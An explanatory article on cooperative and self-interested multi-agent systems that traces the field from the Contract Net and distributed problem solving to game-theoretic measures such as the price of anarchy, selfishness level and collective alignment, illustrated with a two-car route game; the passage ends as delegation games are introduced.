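# Cooperative and self-interested multi-agent systems: who designs the agents and whose goals they serve

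## Agents, designers and the origin of the two framings

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs, called agents, that each choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. The agents share an environment, so the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1970s, at first for jobs like tracking vehicles with scattered sensors. They call a system cooperative when all its agents serve one common goal, and self-interested when each agent serves the goals of the person or organisation behind it.

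Scheduling assistants illustrate the difference. A patient and a physiotherapist who need to find an hour together might each leave the search to a program with access to their calendar. The programs exchange proposals until they settle on a time. The patient and the physiotherapist are the principals, the people the agents act for. The designers are whoever wrote the programs and decided what counts as a good slot and how readily to give way. Someone who writes an assistant for their own use is both designer and principal, but most people use a program that somebody else designed.

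If the clinic supplied both programs and set them to find the hour that loses the two people the least time in total, the programs could share the calendars and compare them, and the system would be cooperative. If the programs came from two companies, each of which promised to keep its customers' mornings free, each program would have a reason to hide some free hours, and the system would be self-interested. The label describes whose goals a program serves, not whether it is greedy, so a self-interested assistant will still accommodate other people if its principal likes to.

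### Payoffs, equilibrium and total welfare

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) also mentions assistants that arrange meetings, but its worked example is simpler. Two self-driving cars each choose between route A, the autobahn, and route B, which runs along the beachfront. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. Each car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but if both pick the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. In the paper, the passengers' payoffs can also differ from the cars', which makes the example a "delegation game", but the cars alone are enough to explain the basic ideas. In each cell below, the first number is the first car's payoff.

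| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the second car takes route A, the first gets 3 by taking A and 2 by taking B. If the second takes B, the first gets 6 by taking A and nothing by taking B. The first car does better on A in both cases, and so does the second, because the game is symmetrical. Two cars that each pursue their own payoff therefore both take A, the autobahn, and get 3 each.

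This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. A car that left the autobahn by itself would lower its payoff from 3 to 2. No other outcome in the table has this property. When the cars split, the one on the beachfront can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching, and when both are on the beachfront, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 6.

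The usual standard for judging the system as a whole is total welfare, the sum of the parties' payoffs. Total welfare is 6 when both cars take the autobahn and 8 when they split between the roads. (Sourbut and colleagues use the average, so their figures are 3 and 4, but the ranking is the same.) The self-interested cars therefore end up 2 below the maximum, although neither has made a mistake.

The result of 3 and 3 is efficient in one standard sense. It is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one car better off without making the other worse off. Either split leaves one car with only 2, and putting both cars on the beachfront gives both nothing. Each split is also Pareto optimal, so the Pareto test rules out only the outcome with both cars on the beachfront. The test does not rank a total of 8 above a total of 6, because it does not weigh one party's gain against another's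 loss.

That conclusion applies to the four outcomes individually. If the cars could toss a coin for the autobahn, each would expect a payoff of 4, the average of 6 and 2, which is better than the certain 3. But the loser, who is due to take the beachfront for 2, could still get 3 by taking the autobahn, so the arrangement works only if something holds the loser to it.

A single designer who owns both cars can give each car the total as its payoff. Each car then gets 8 from a split, 6 if both take the autobahn and 0 if both take the beachfront. Once the cars are in a split, neither has any reason to switch roads. But the common goal doesn't determine which car goes where. If each car's program predicts that the other will take the beachfront, both end up on the autobahn with a total of 6, as before, even though their goals no longer conflict. The first researchers in the field worked almost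 entirely on problems of this sort, in which the agents share a goal but someone still has to settle who does what.

### Distributed problem solving

In June 1980, 22 people met at Endicott House for the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence, the use of several separate problem solvers for tasks that seem unsuited to one machine. Davis (1980), in *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI*, contrasted the subject with ordinary distributed processing. A computer network that carries many unrelated jobs has to broker compromises between users who want different things, whereas the machines in a distributed problem solver all work on a single task and nothing else. Davis therefore assumed the machines would try to cooperate and asked how "systems that are perfectly willing to accommodate one another" could become an effective team. Jeff Barnett, who worked on sensor networks at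 the University of Southern California, added in the same report that where everything down to the operating system shares one goal, the parts do not compete for resources in the usual sense, and the network should allocate resources for the good of the whole.

The best-known product of this period is the Contract Net, a set of rules by which machines in a network hand out work. Reid Smith introduced it in a short paper, *The Contract Net* (1977), and gave the full specification in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). It is meant to help a machine with a task find the most suitable idle machine to do it when no central controller keeps track of them all.

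The procedure has three basic messages. A machine with a task becomes the manager for that task and broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes it and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle machines that meet the conditions rank the announcements and send a bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and sends an award to the winner, which becomes the contractor. A contractor may split its task into parts and announce those, so the same machine can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

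Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some machines can compute but have no sensors, so they need signals from others. Machine 25 announces a signal task open only to machines in a certain area that have sensors. Each bid must give the machine's position and list its sensors. Machine 42 bids with its position and three sensors, and machine 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. Managers, the machines that award contracts, select for a good spread of positions and sensor types, while sensor machines favor the nearest manager, because a short link is less likely to cause trouble. Smith counted the ability to reconcile such criteria among the protocol's advantages, but here the same designer set both criteria to help produce a single map.

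The original Contract Net has contracts and bids but no prices, so its commercial vocabulary can mislead. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) pointed out that a machine receiving an announcement sends an honest estimate of how well it would do the job, without needing payment or any other reason to do it for someone else. Without a common owner, relying on such estimates no longer looks safe, since a contractor could overstate its abilities to win work or understate them to avoid it. *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations* (Sandholm, 1993) adapted the scheme for the dispatch centres of different transport companies and based the bidding on marginal cost, which is what a job adds to the cost of the work a centre has already accepted.

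Cooperative machines can still interfere with each other, and a second project of the time set out to study how. Lesser and Corkill's *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (1983) describes a simulator of machines spread over an area, each with acoustic sensors of limited range and accuracy. Together the machines have to produce one map of the vehicles moving through. Data from a single sensor can produce "ghosts", vehicles that do not exist, or miss real ones, and the radio links cannot carry all the raw data to one place. The machines therefore exchange tentative conclusions. If one machine reports that a vehicle of a certain type is heading east, its neighbour can look for that vehicle in its own noisy signal, and if the two agree, both conclusions become more credible.

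Lesser and Corkill built the testbed because of the results of a smaller trial, in which three copies of a speech-recognition program each received one part of an utterance and shared partial results. The system worked well, and its performance declined only gradually with as many as half of the messages lost. But the copies also wasted effort, even though their goals did not conflict. A copy with poor data would quickly reach a wrong answer and send it to copies with good data, which then spent their time on it. Other copies finished their own part and, unable to switch to new work, produced alternative, worse solutions.

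The researchers therefore measured success from outside the system. According to Durfee and Rosenschein, they most often used the testbed to measure how long the whole network took to reach a correct picture of vehicle movements, and they judged a coordination method good if that time stayed acceptable despite lost messages, noisy data and broken machines.

### Rational agents

At Stanford, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) challenged this way of working in *Deals Among Rational Agents*. They observed that virtually everyone in the field assumed agents with "identical or non-conflicting goals", which help one another and carry out whatever task another agent requests. They called this the benevolent agent assumption and proposed to drop it, because agents in the real world have their own goals and will not necessarily help. They also thought that agents' goals seldom conflict completely.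 Their examples included automated secretaries that have to agree on a schedule while each represents its owner's wishes, and military vehicles from two allied armies that meet in the field with different orders. Even robots that share the single goal of building a space station may need to negotiate when fuel runs low or a part drifts off.

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Rosenschein and Genesereth borrowed its payoff matrix, the same kind of table as the one for the two cars, but they thought its notion of rationality was too loose for anyone who wants to program an agent and prove that its behaviour is rational. They also added communication to the matrix. Each agent picks a fallback move and at the same time submits a list of the joint outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fair arbiter picks one outcome from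 the overlap and the agents must carry it out. Otherwise, they make their fallback moves.

They tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of self-interest that defeats itself. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Under the new rules, each player can safely list its own favourite outcome. It leaves out cooperating alone, which is worse than having no deal, and mutual defection, which is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. It can also work out that the other player will reject its favourite outcome, so it loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation to the list. The two lists then overlap only on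 mutual cooperation, which resolves the dilemma.

The two cars are a harder case for the same rules. Each car can get 3 without a deal, so each has reason to list only the split that gives it the autobahn. The lists do not overlap, and both cars take the autobahn as before. To handle this difficulty in other games, Rosenschein and Genesereth allowed composite offers. A composite offer is a bundle of outcomes that the other side must match exactly, and one of the outcomes is then chosen at random. Both cars can offer a bundle of the two splits, which is the coin toss described earlier and is worth 4 to each.

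All of this depends on binding promises. Rosenschein and Genesereth assumed an arbiter whose decisions the agents must obey. Without one, the car that loses the toss would gain by breaking its word. The owner of the machines in a single laboratory can enforce such decisions, but between rival companies someone would have to create a means of enforcement. Still, the paper freed researchers from having to build a willingness to cooperate into the agents beforehand, and let them ask under what conditions agents that look after their own principals will reach useful agreements.

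For some years, "multi-agent system" referred only to this newer work, not to distributed problem solving. Durfee and Rosenschein complained that by 1994 people used the term for almost any system with several interacting parts.

The contrast remains in textbooks. In *Working Together*, the slides for a chapter of his textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Michael Wooldridge writes that whoever owns the whole system can design its agents to help each other whenever asked, whereas agents that represent different individuals or organisations will further their own interests, possibly at the expense of others. In the *Multiagent Framework* chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth instead define the extremes by payoffs: fully cooperative agents share one utility function, and fully competitive agents win only when others lose. They note in an earlier edition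 that most real cases fall between these extremes. For example, two neighbouring shops both want a clean street but compete for customers.

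## What makes a system cooperative or self-interested

Many systems are harder to label as cooperative or self-interested than the clinic's two scheduling programs. By 1994 researchers had proposed three tests for a cooperative system: whether its agents are benevolent, whether they have a common goal, and whether one central designer made them. Durfee and Rosenschein found an argument for each test and an example that casts doubt on it.

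### Benevolent agents

In this debate, agents are called benevolent if they help each other whenever they can. The Contract Net assumes that its agents are benevolent, so its designer did not need payments or threats to get them to cooperate.

But agents that want to help may still help badly. A machine may be busy with a task that any other machine could have done when an important task arrives that only it can do, and the important task then goes unclaimed. Several machines may also take on duplicate or incompatible work. Benevolence can still serve as a definition despite these failures, but it is a test of the agents' motives and predicts little about their results. Durfee, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, later named the two things agents need to work together well: coherence, which is wanting to work together, and competence, which is knowing how.

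Researchers also disagree about what benevolence is. Mohamed and Huhns collected the rival definitions in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*. Some researchers call an agent benevolent if it accepts every request for help. Rosenschein and Genesereth used the term for agents whose goals coincide or at least do not conflict. Others require a benevolent agent to help without being asked. In 1987, Durfee and co-workers objected that agents with a shared goal are selfish, because each acts only on its own interpretation of that goal.

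Mohamed and Huhns use "benevolent" in a sense closer to its everyday meaning. Their benevolent agent helps voluntarily, for the good of its society and without expecting an immediate reward. The help neither advances nor blocks the goal the agent is pursuing. Their example is a car that stops to drag a mattress off the road. In their simulator's default settings, a car takes 10 time steps to remove the mattress and 5 to drive around it. The helpful car therefore loses 5 steps and saves 5 for each car behind it, so the group saves time overall if two or more cars are behind it and neither gains nor loses time if there is only one.

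Benevolence and cooperation can each occur without the other. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) reports a panel discussion in which Timothy Norman described an agent that has agreed to plan a computer network and pays another agent to survey the site. The surveyor knows the survey's purpose and helps achieve it, but its own aim is the fee. Norman, who held the strictest view on the panel, did not count this as cooperation. He would have if both agents belonged to one organisation and the survey served that organisation's goals. Conversely, a sensor machine that contributes to a common map should refuse a neighbour's request when it has something more useful to do. The machine is cooperative, but it is not benevolent in the sense that requires an agent to accept every request.

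### A common goal

A common goal would explain why agents help each other, since each has a reason to contribute to an outcome they all value. It is harder to say how much their goals must agree for the system to count as cooperative. Two contestants, for example, both want the contest to take place, but each wants to win it.

Durfee and Rosenschein took their other awkward case from PERSUADER, a program for labour disputes. In *Dispute Mediation*, Sycara (1990) described PERSUADER as mediating hypothetical negotiations by suggesting a settlement to the two sides. If one side rejects the settlement, the program either improves it or produces arguments meant to change that side's view of it. Labour and management share the goal of signing a contract, but they rank the possible contracts very differently. Durfee and Rosenschein asked whether this was distributed problem solving and left the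 question open. In *Argumentation*, Sycara (1989) had called the agents in such disputes "non fully cooperative", which seems fair.

Comparing the agents' payoffs gives a more precise answer. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define a common-payoff game as one in which every outcome gives all players equal payoffs. Neither the contest nor the labour dispute meets this definition. In the dispute, a higher wage is better for one side and worse for the other. The definition is strict, so agents that work for different people will rarely meet it exactly.

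Agents can share a goal without cooperating. Norman borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which two people paint the same house. Both want the house painted, but if neither knows or cares that the other is at work, they are not painting it together. In "cooperative system", the word "cooperative" describes the goals designers gave the agents, while "cooperation" describes what agents do. Self-interested agents often cooperate, and agents in a cooperative system sometimes fail to.

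### A central designer

The newest test in 1994 was whether a system had a central designer, and Durfee and Rosenschein thought it covered the other two, common goals and benevolence. A designer who builds all the agents will give them the same goals and, wanting them to work as a whole, will probably make each one benevolent. The designer can also standardise how the agents express their preferences. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues drew the same inference in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2018), concluding that researchers can assume neither full control nor benevolence in an open system, which agents from any designer can enter and leave.

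Shoham and Leyton-Brown give practical reasons for using several agents even when one designer's goal governs everything and the agents could simply be sensors and limbs that carry out the designer's plan. A central controller may be infeasible, or it may waste computing power that is already spread out, as in a network of sensors with weak batteries and little bandwidth.

The test is unclear when a designer decides some things about an agent but not others. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied rules that a designer fixes in advance so that programs from many programmers can coexist, and applied them to mobile robots. If a single legislature writes such laws and every agent obeys them, the agents have a common designer in one respect. But very different agents may still come and go, each with its own law-abiding plans. Durfee and Rosenschein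 concluded that the classification would stay arbitrary until someone specified which parts of an agent the common designer has to dictate.

Obedience is a further problem. Tennenholtz (1998) noted that the theory of social laws assumes agents will follow the law, although agents from different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. Two games show when this matters. In the first, from Shoham and Leyton-Brown's book, two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. A law that tells everyone to keep right needs no enforcement and no change to the drivers' goals, because a driver who expects others to obey can only lose by breaking it. In the second game, the choice between the autobahn and the beachfront, a car that the law sent to the beachfront would gain by disobeying, so someone has to change the drivers'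 goals, punish disobedience or control the car directly.

### What an observer can see

Agents that share a goal sometimes distract and hinder each other. Durfee and Rosenschein therefore thought that an observer could not classify a system just by watching it. The observer would have to look inside the agents for common goals or find out how the system came to be built.

An observer can just as easily see cooperation where none is intended. Norman imagined a lorry that moves to the inside lane of a motorway as a car comes up behind it. This looks considerate to the car's driver, but the lorry driver may be about to leave the motorway and may not have seen the car. Stan Franklin, another member of the panel, mentioned robots that gather pucks. Each robot moves in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and sets out in another direction. The robots seem to be working together,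 although each only follows its own routine. Franklin was willing to call this cooperation without intention, but Norman was not.

The methods that agents use also don't show whether a system is cooperative or self-interested. Billhardt and colleagues coordinated a fleet of ambulances, a largely closed system, with an algorithm that simulates many auctions at once. Someone who saw only the bids might well guess that the ambulances had competing owners.

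An experimenter who can change the payoffs would learn more about the system than someone who only watches it. If a car stays on the beachfront road when switching to the autobahn would increase its payoff, something other than its own payoff is guiding it. The experimenter still would not know whether the car shares a goal with the other car, is following a law or has a passenger who wants to help others.

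### Layers and research agendas

Under all three tests, cooperative systems are a special case of multi-agent systems. Durfee and Rosenschein also offered two ways to relate the research fields without sorting the systems.

One way to relate the two fields is to treat them as layers. Researchers who study self-interested agents assume little about them except that they are rational, and look for incentives that would lead them to tell the truth or share resources fairly. Researchers in distributed problem solving assume that agents are truthful and keep their promises, and study how to build a system from them that does a useful job. The first layer thus leads from individual decisions to dependable interactions, and the second from those interactions to results. Work on the first layer continues. In the Oxford doctoral dissertation *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent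 Systems*, Hyland (2026) asks how self-interest can be harnessed to achieve desirable outcomes.

The remaining view is that "cooperative" and "self-interested" describe research agendas. Durfee and Rosenschein compared two projects in which agents build a joint plan out of local pieces. In partial global planning, each agent keeps a model of what groups of other agents intend and adjusts its own plan to fit. The researchers studied how efficiently the agents could coordinate and how well the method withstood lost messages and broken machines. Ephrati and Rosenschein gave their agents a similar task but studied whether the method would work with insincere agents that try to manipulate the plan, and they ignored communication failures. The systems had much in common, and a researcher could have asked either question about either system.

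Durfee and Rosenschein use a table to classify research by which properties of the agents, the environment and the system as a whole are fixed and which vary. In research on self-interested agents, the environment is fixed and the agents vary, and the aim is a fixed internal property of the system, such as honesty or fair access to resources. In distributed problem solving, the agents are fixed and the environment varies, and the aim is a fixed external property, such as an answer on time. A last row, labelled with a question mark, fixes both agents and environment and lets the properties of the system vary. They speculated that some work on artificial life or neural networks might belong there. They expected few systems to fit a row neatly, but thought most projects would lean toward one, because a researcher who varies too much at once cannot learn anything systematically.

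This explains why two groups could study similar programs and write very different papers. It is less helpful in deciding how to build a system, so Durfee and Rosenschein based their advice there on how much control the designers have. They recommended the methods of distributed problem solving for software that manages a computer network, where the designers control the implementation and want as few user complaints as possible. For an open system in which standard protocols are brittle or missing, they thought it more promising to start from the agents' own preferences and let ways of interacting emerge.

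### Who designs, who benefits and who judges

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: who designs the agents, whose benefit they pursue, and who judges the result. In the vehicle-monitoring network, the answer to all three was the same group of researchers, so nobody needed to separate the questions, but in other systems the answers can differ.

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, classed agents as cooperative if they work toward the same goal and as self-motivated if they try to maximise their own benefits. She treated whether their designers can agree on rules of interaction beforehand as a separate question. In her example, enterprises trade goods on the web, and each has a buying agent and a selling agent. The two agents of one enterprise are cooperative because both work to increase its profits. When a buying agent deals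 with another enterprise's selling agent, both are self-motivated, though both may gain from a sale and their designers may well have agreed on the rules. The same buying agent can therefore be part of a cooperative system or a self-interested one, depending on which other agents the system includes.

Crossing the number of designers with the agents' goals gives four cases.

| | Agents share a goal | Agents have separate goals |
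|---|---|---|
| **One designer** | The buying and selling agents of one enterprise | Copies of one company's language model that bid for premises on behalf of two rival shops |
| **Several designers** | Search robots that two relief agencies build separately and send to the same earthquake | Agents of different airlines that compete for landing slots at one airport |

Whether a system is cooperative depends on the goals its agents serve, so the two cases on the left are cooperative and the two on the right are self-interested. Counting designers would give the same answer in the top left and bottom right cases, which is probably why having a central designer seemed like a good test.

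The rival shops are the clearest exception. Suppose each shop hires an LLM agent, which uses a large language model to decide what to do, and both agents come from the same company. The agents may be identical except for their instructions, but each has to win the premises for its own shop, and only one can. Durfee and Rosenschein wondered whether agents need an identical design, down to the smallest detail, to count as distributed problem solvers. Here even an identical design is not enough, because the shops supply the goals after the agents are designed.

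The relief agencies, by contrast, both want every survivor found, no matter whose robot finds them, so their robots' goals don't conflict. The robots may still search the same street twice because neither agency knows how the other programmed its robots.

Some systems are partly cooperative and partly self-interested. Kraus mentions self-motivated agents that cooperate on a particular job, such as taxi drivers with different kinds of cab who form a coalition to carry loads that none could manage alone. The drivers want to do the job together, but each still wants the largest possible share of the fare.

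It also matters who judges the system, as the airport example shows. Kraus cites the problem of finding a mechanism that gives priority to planes with less fuel. An airline's agent may aim only to land that airline's planes early. Priority for low fuel is a standard for the airport as a whole, and it could be a good one even if no agent there had it as a goal.

Using total welfare, the usual standard, also requires someone to decide how much one party's payoff counts against another's. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change any of its choices. But it can change which outcome has the higher total. If the first car's payoffs are multiplied by 10, the total is 33 when both cars take the autobahn, 62 when only the first car does and 26 when only the second does. Sending only the first car to the beachfront used to be one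 of the two best outcomes, but its total is now lower than when both cars take the autobahn. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to adding up payments in different currencies without knowing the exchange rates.

### Ties between designers

Separate designers are seldom completely independent. They may answer to a common authority, share a stake in the result, or be affected by what the others build. These ties can be called "designer interdependence", though the term is not standard.

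A game from Shoham and Leyton-Brown shows how much the kind of tie matters. Two people share a network. Under TCP, the rules that govern internet traffic, a computer that meets congestion should send more slowly for a while. Each user can install a correct program, which slows down, or a defective one, which does not. If both install the correct program, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both install the defective one, each delay is 3 milliseconds. If they choose differently, the user with the defective program has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

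In the game as it stands, the users are connected only by the effect of each one's choice on the other. Installing the defective program cuts a user's delay from 1 millisecond to 0 if the other user does not install it, and from 4 to 3 if the other does. Both users therefore install it and wait 3 milliseconds instead of 1, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma. Agents in a shared environment nearly always affect each other, but this does not make them cooperative.

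If the users had a common employer who could forbid the defective program and check what they install, each would have a delay of 1 millisecond. The employer would change what the users can do but not their goals, since each would still care only about their own connection. An authority can also use penalties. Durfee lists disincentives for individualism as one possible source of coherence, along with designing agents to work together and offering payoffs that agents can earn only through collective effort.

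A shared stake changes the users' goals, and its exact form matters. Suppose both users lose money in proportion to their total delay. If the other user has the correct program, installing it too gives a total of 2 milliseconds instead of 4. If the other has the defective program, installing the correct one gives 4 instead of 6. Both users therefore choose the correct program without supervision. But suppose they are working on a joint project and their loss depends only on the slower connection. A user who expects the other to install the defective program then does better to install it too, because the slower connection has a delay of 3 milliseconds rather than 4. Both outcomes in which the users install the same program are Nash equilibria, so two people with exactly the same stake can still get stuck in the worse one.

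Designers who pursue a shared interest can hurt other designers. Norman's example for the panel was an alliance between two fictional airlines. Air International flies between London and cities abroad, and GB Airlines flies between London and the rest of Britain. By selling joint journeys such as Paris to Edinburgh, they can offer more routes with little investment. A third company, Euro Jet, already flies from Paris to Edinburgh and will probably lose revenue. The partners share an interest in the joint route, but it affects Euro Jet only by harming it.

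### Self-interest and selfishness

Cooperative agents can thus treat outsiders harshly. A self-interested agent can be kind, since the outcomes it pursues can include good things happening to others, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown note.

In the two-car example, suppose the first car's passenger is generous and counts each unit of the other car's payoff as half a unit of their own. The second car's passenger cares only about their own trip, so that car takes the autobahn. For the generous passenger, joining it there is worth 3 plus half of 3, or 4.5, while the beachfront is worth 2 plus half of 6, or 5. A car that serves this passenger faithfully takes the beachfront, which raises the total of the original payoffs from 6 to 8. Any passenger who gives the other's payoff more than a third of the weight of their own would also prefer the beachfront. The system is still self-interested, because each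 car pursues its own passenger's goals.

If both passengers are this generous, each car does best to take the road the other does not, so it has to predict the other's choice. If each predicts that the other will take the autobahn, both take the beachfront and each gets a payoff of 0.

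## Measuring how far agents' goals match the collective goal

Agents can share a collective goal to any degree, which the labels "cooperative" and "self-interested" do not express. For example, the generous passengers in the two-car example care about the other car's payoff, but less than about their own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games along a scale from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict. The two cars have mixed motives because both would rather share the autobahn than the beachfront, but each wants the autobahn to itself.

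Pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player makes pure conflict even rarer, since two of the three can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models mixed motives by making an agent's payoff a weighted average, α times its private payoff plus 1 − α times a payoff that the whole team shares. A purely self-interested agent has an α of 1, and a fully cooperative one has an α of 0. This formula suits a designer who can set α. Measuring how well the goals of existing agents match requires comparing their payoffs, and different measures can give very different results for the same game.

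### The price of anarchy

In *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009, first published in 1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou asked how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly and no authority manages the whole network. They proposed measuring this loss by the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible total to the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. For the two cars, these totals are 8 and 6, so the price of anarchy is 8/6, or about 1.33.

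For delays, where less is better, the ratio is inverted, so the equilibrium total is divided by the best possible total. The two users who share a network have a total delay of 6 milliseconds in equilibrium and 2 at best, so their price of anarchy is 3. With either ratio, a value of 1 means that selfish choices do not make the total worse.

Researchers often prove limits on the ratio for a whole class of games. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* cites a result by Roughgarden and Tardos on road traffic. If travel time grows linearly with congestion, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, but if it can grow nonlinearly, there is no limit. (That the two cars also have a ratio of 4/3 is a coincidence.)

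*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each agent therefore bids less than the prompt is worth to it, and the agent that values the prompt most may lose to one that lowered its bid less. In general, an equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve only about 63% of the best possible welfare. If at least two agents always value the prompt at half the expected top value or more, the guarantee rises to about 82%, because their competition keeps the winning bid up.

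The price of anarchy has three weaknesses. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) points out that bounds on it are meaningful only if the participants reach an equilibrium. The ratio also changes when the same amount is added to every payoff, even though the players would behave the same way. In the two-car game, adding 10 to every payoff would change the ratio to 28/26, or about 1.08, while subtracting 3 would make the equilibrium total 0 and the ratio undefined. Finally, the ratio measures how much total payoff is lost at equilibrium, not how much the players' goals conflict. If the payoffs in a game always add up to the same total, the price of anarchy is 1 at any equilibrium, even if the players are complete opponents.

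### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much the agents' goals would have to change for some outcome with the highest total welfare to become a Nash equilibrium. They add α times the total welfare to every agent's payoff, and the selfishness level is the smallest α that achieves this.

In the two-car game, the total payoff is 8 when the first car takes the autobahn and the second takes the beachfront. The second car's own payoff is 2, so it now gets 2 + 8α. Moving to the autobahn would raise its own payoff to 3 but lower the total to 6, giving it 3 + 6α. The second car stays if 2 + 8α is at least 3 + 6α, which means α must be at least 1/2. The first car has no reason to move, whatever α is, because both cars would then get nothing. The selfishness level is therefore 1/2.

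A quicker way to find the level is to divide an agent's gain from moving by the resulting loss to the total. The second car gains 1 by moving and lowers the total by 2, so the ratio is again 1/2. Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of the move. If agents could gain from several moves away from the best outcome, the level is the largest appeal factor among those moves.

A car that values its own payoff plus half the total gives its own payoff a weight of 1.5 and the other car's a weight of 0.5. It therefore values the other car's payoff a third as much as its own, which is the threshold at which a generous passenger becomes willing to take the beachfront. The cars could also reach this threshold without outside money if each gave a quarter of its payoff to the other. The car on the beachfront would then keep 1.5 of its own payoff and receive 1.5 from the other car, for a total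 of 3, the same as it would get on the autobahn.

Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, does not change the selfishness level. The level can also reflect temptations that the price of anarchy does not measure. In a public goods game, players contribute money to a fund, which is doubled and divided equally among them. The price of anarchy is 2 whether there are 4 players or 100, but the selfishness level rises from 0.5 to 0.98 because each player in the larger group gets back less of their own contribution.

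Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate a related number for games too complex to write as a payoff table. They train agents that each keep their whole reward, then retrain them while the agents exchange more and more of it. The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still does as well as one trained on the team's total. In one of two apple-harvesting games with seven agents, the group's average total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. No smaller share gave a higher total, although an equal split would have left each agent with only 14% of its own reward.

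### Collective alignment

The selfishness level depends on the moves that tempt agents away from the best outcome. Sourbut and colleagues instead measure how similar the agents' preferences are over all outcomes. Their measure, collective alignment, is 1 when all agents have identical preferences and 0 when their preferences cancel out completely.

The calculation first puts the agents' payoffs on a common scale. The first car's payoffs are 3, 6, 2 and 0, with a mean of 2.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. The size (Euclidean norm) of these four numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, √18.75 ≈ 4.33. Dividing each number by 4.33 gives the first column below. The second car's column is calculated the same way, and the average of the two columns stands for an imaginary agent that cares only about total welfare.

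| Outcome | First car | Second car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the autobahn | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Only the first on the autobahn | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
| Only the second on the autobahn | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Both on the beachfront | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

The first car differs from the average by 0.46 in each of the two middle rows and not at all in the others. Its distance from the average is the square root of 0.46² + 0.46², or 0.65. The second car is equally far from the average, so collective alignment is 1 − 0.65, or about 0.35. If the agents' payoffs differed in size, each agent's distance would be weighted in proportion to the size of its payoffs. The result depends a little on the choice of norm. Sourbut and colleagues measure size and distance by the largest single entry in their worked example and get 1/3.

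The three measures disagree most clearly when they are calculated for three other games: the network game, a variant of it in which the users work on a joint project and care only about the slower connection, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers who have lost identical suitcases each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. The airline pays both the lower claim, then takes 2 from the higher claimant and gives 2 to the lower one. If both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99 instead. The other then does better to claim 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both claim 2.

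| Game | Price of anarchy | Selfishness level | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 1.33 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| Network users | 3 | 1/2 | 0.11 |
| Network users on a joint project | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 50 | 1/2 | 0.92 |

The users on the joint project have a selfishness level of 0 because their best outcome is an equilibrium, but the price of anarchy is calculated from their worse equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer proved that a game can have any positive selfishness level and any loss in its best equilibrium, so neither number can be used to predict the other.

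### Control and cooperation in delegation games

So far the cars' payoffs have stood in for everybody's interests. In the full delegation game, Sourbut and colleagues give the passengers payoffs of their own:

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **First car takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The passengers would do best if the first car took the beachfront and the second took the autobahn, for a total of 10. If each car follows its own payoffs, both take the autobahn, and the passengers get 5.

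Such a loss can come from poor control of an agent by its principal or from poor cooperation between agents. Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment, which concerns what the agents want, and capability, which concerns how well they pursue it. This gives four quantities, each between 0 and 1.

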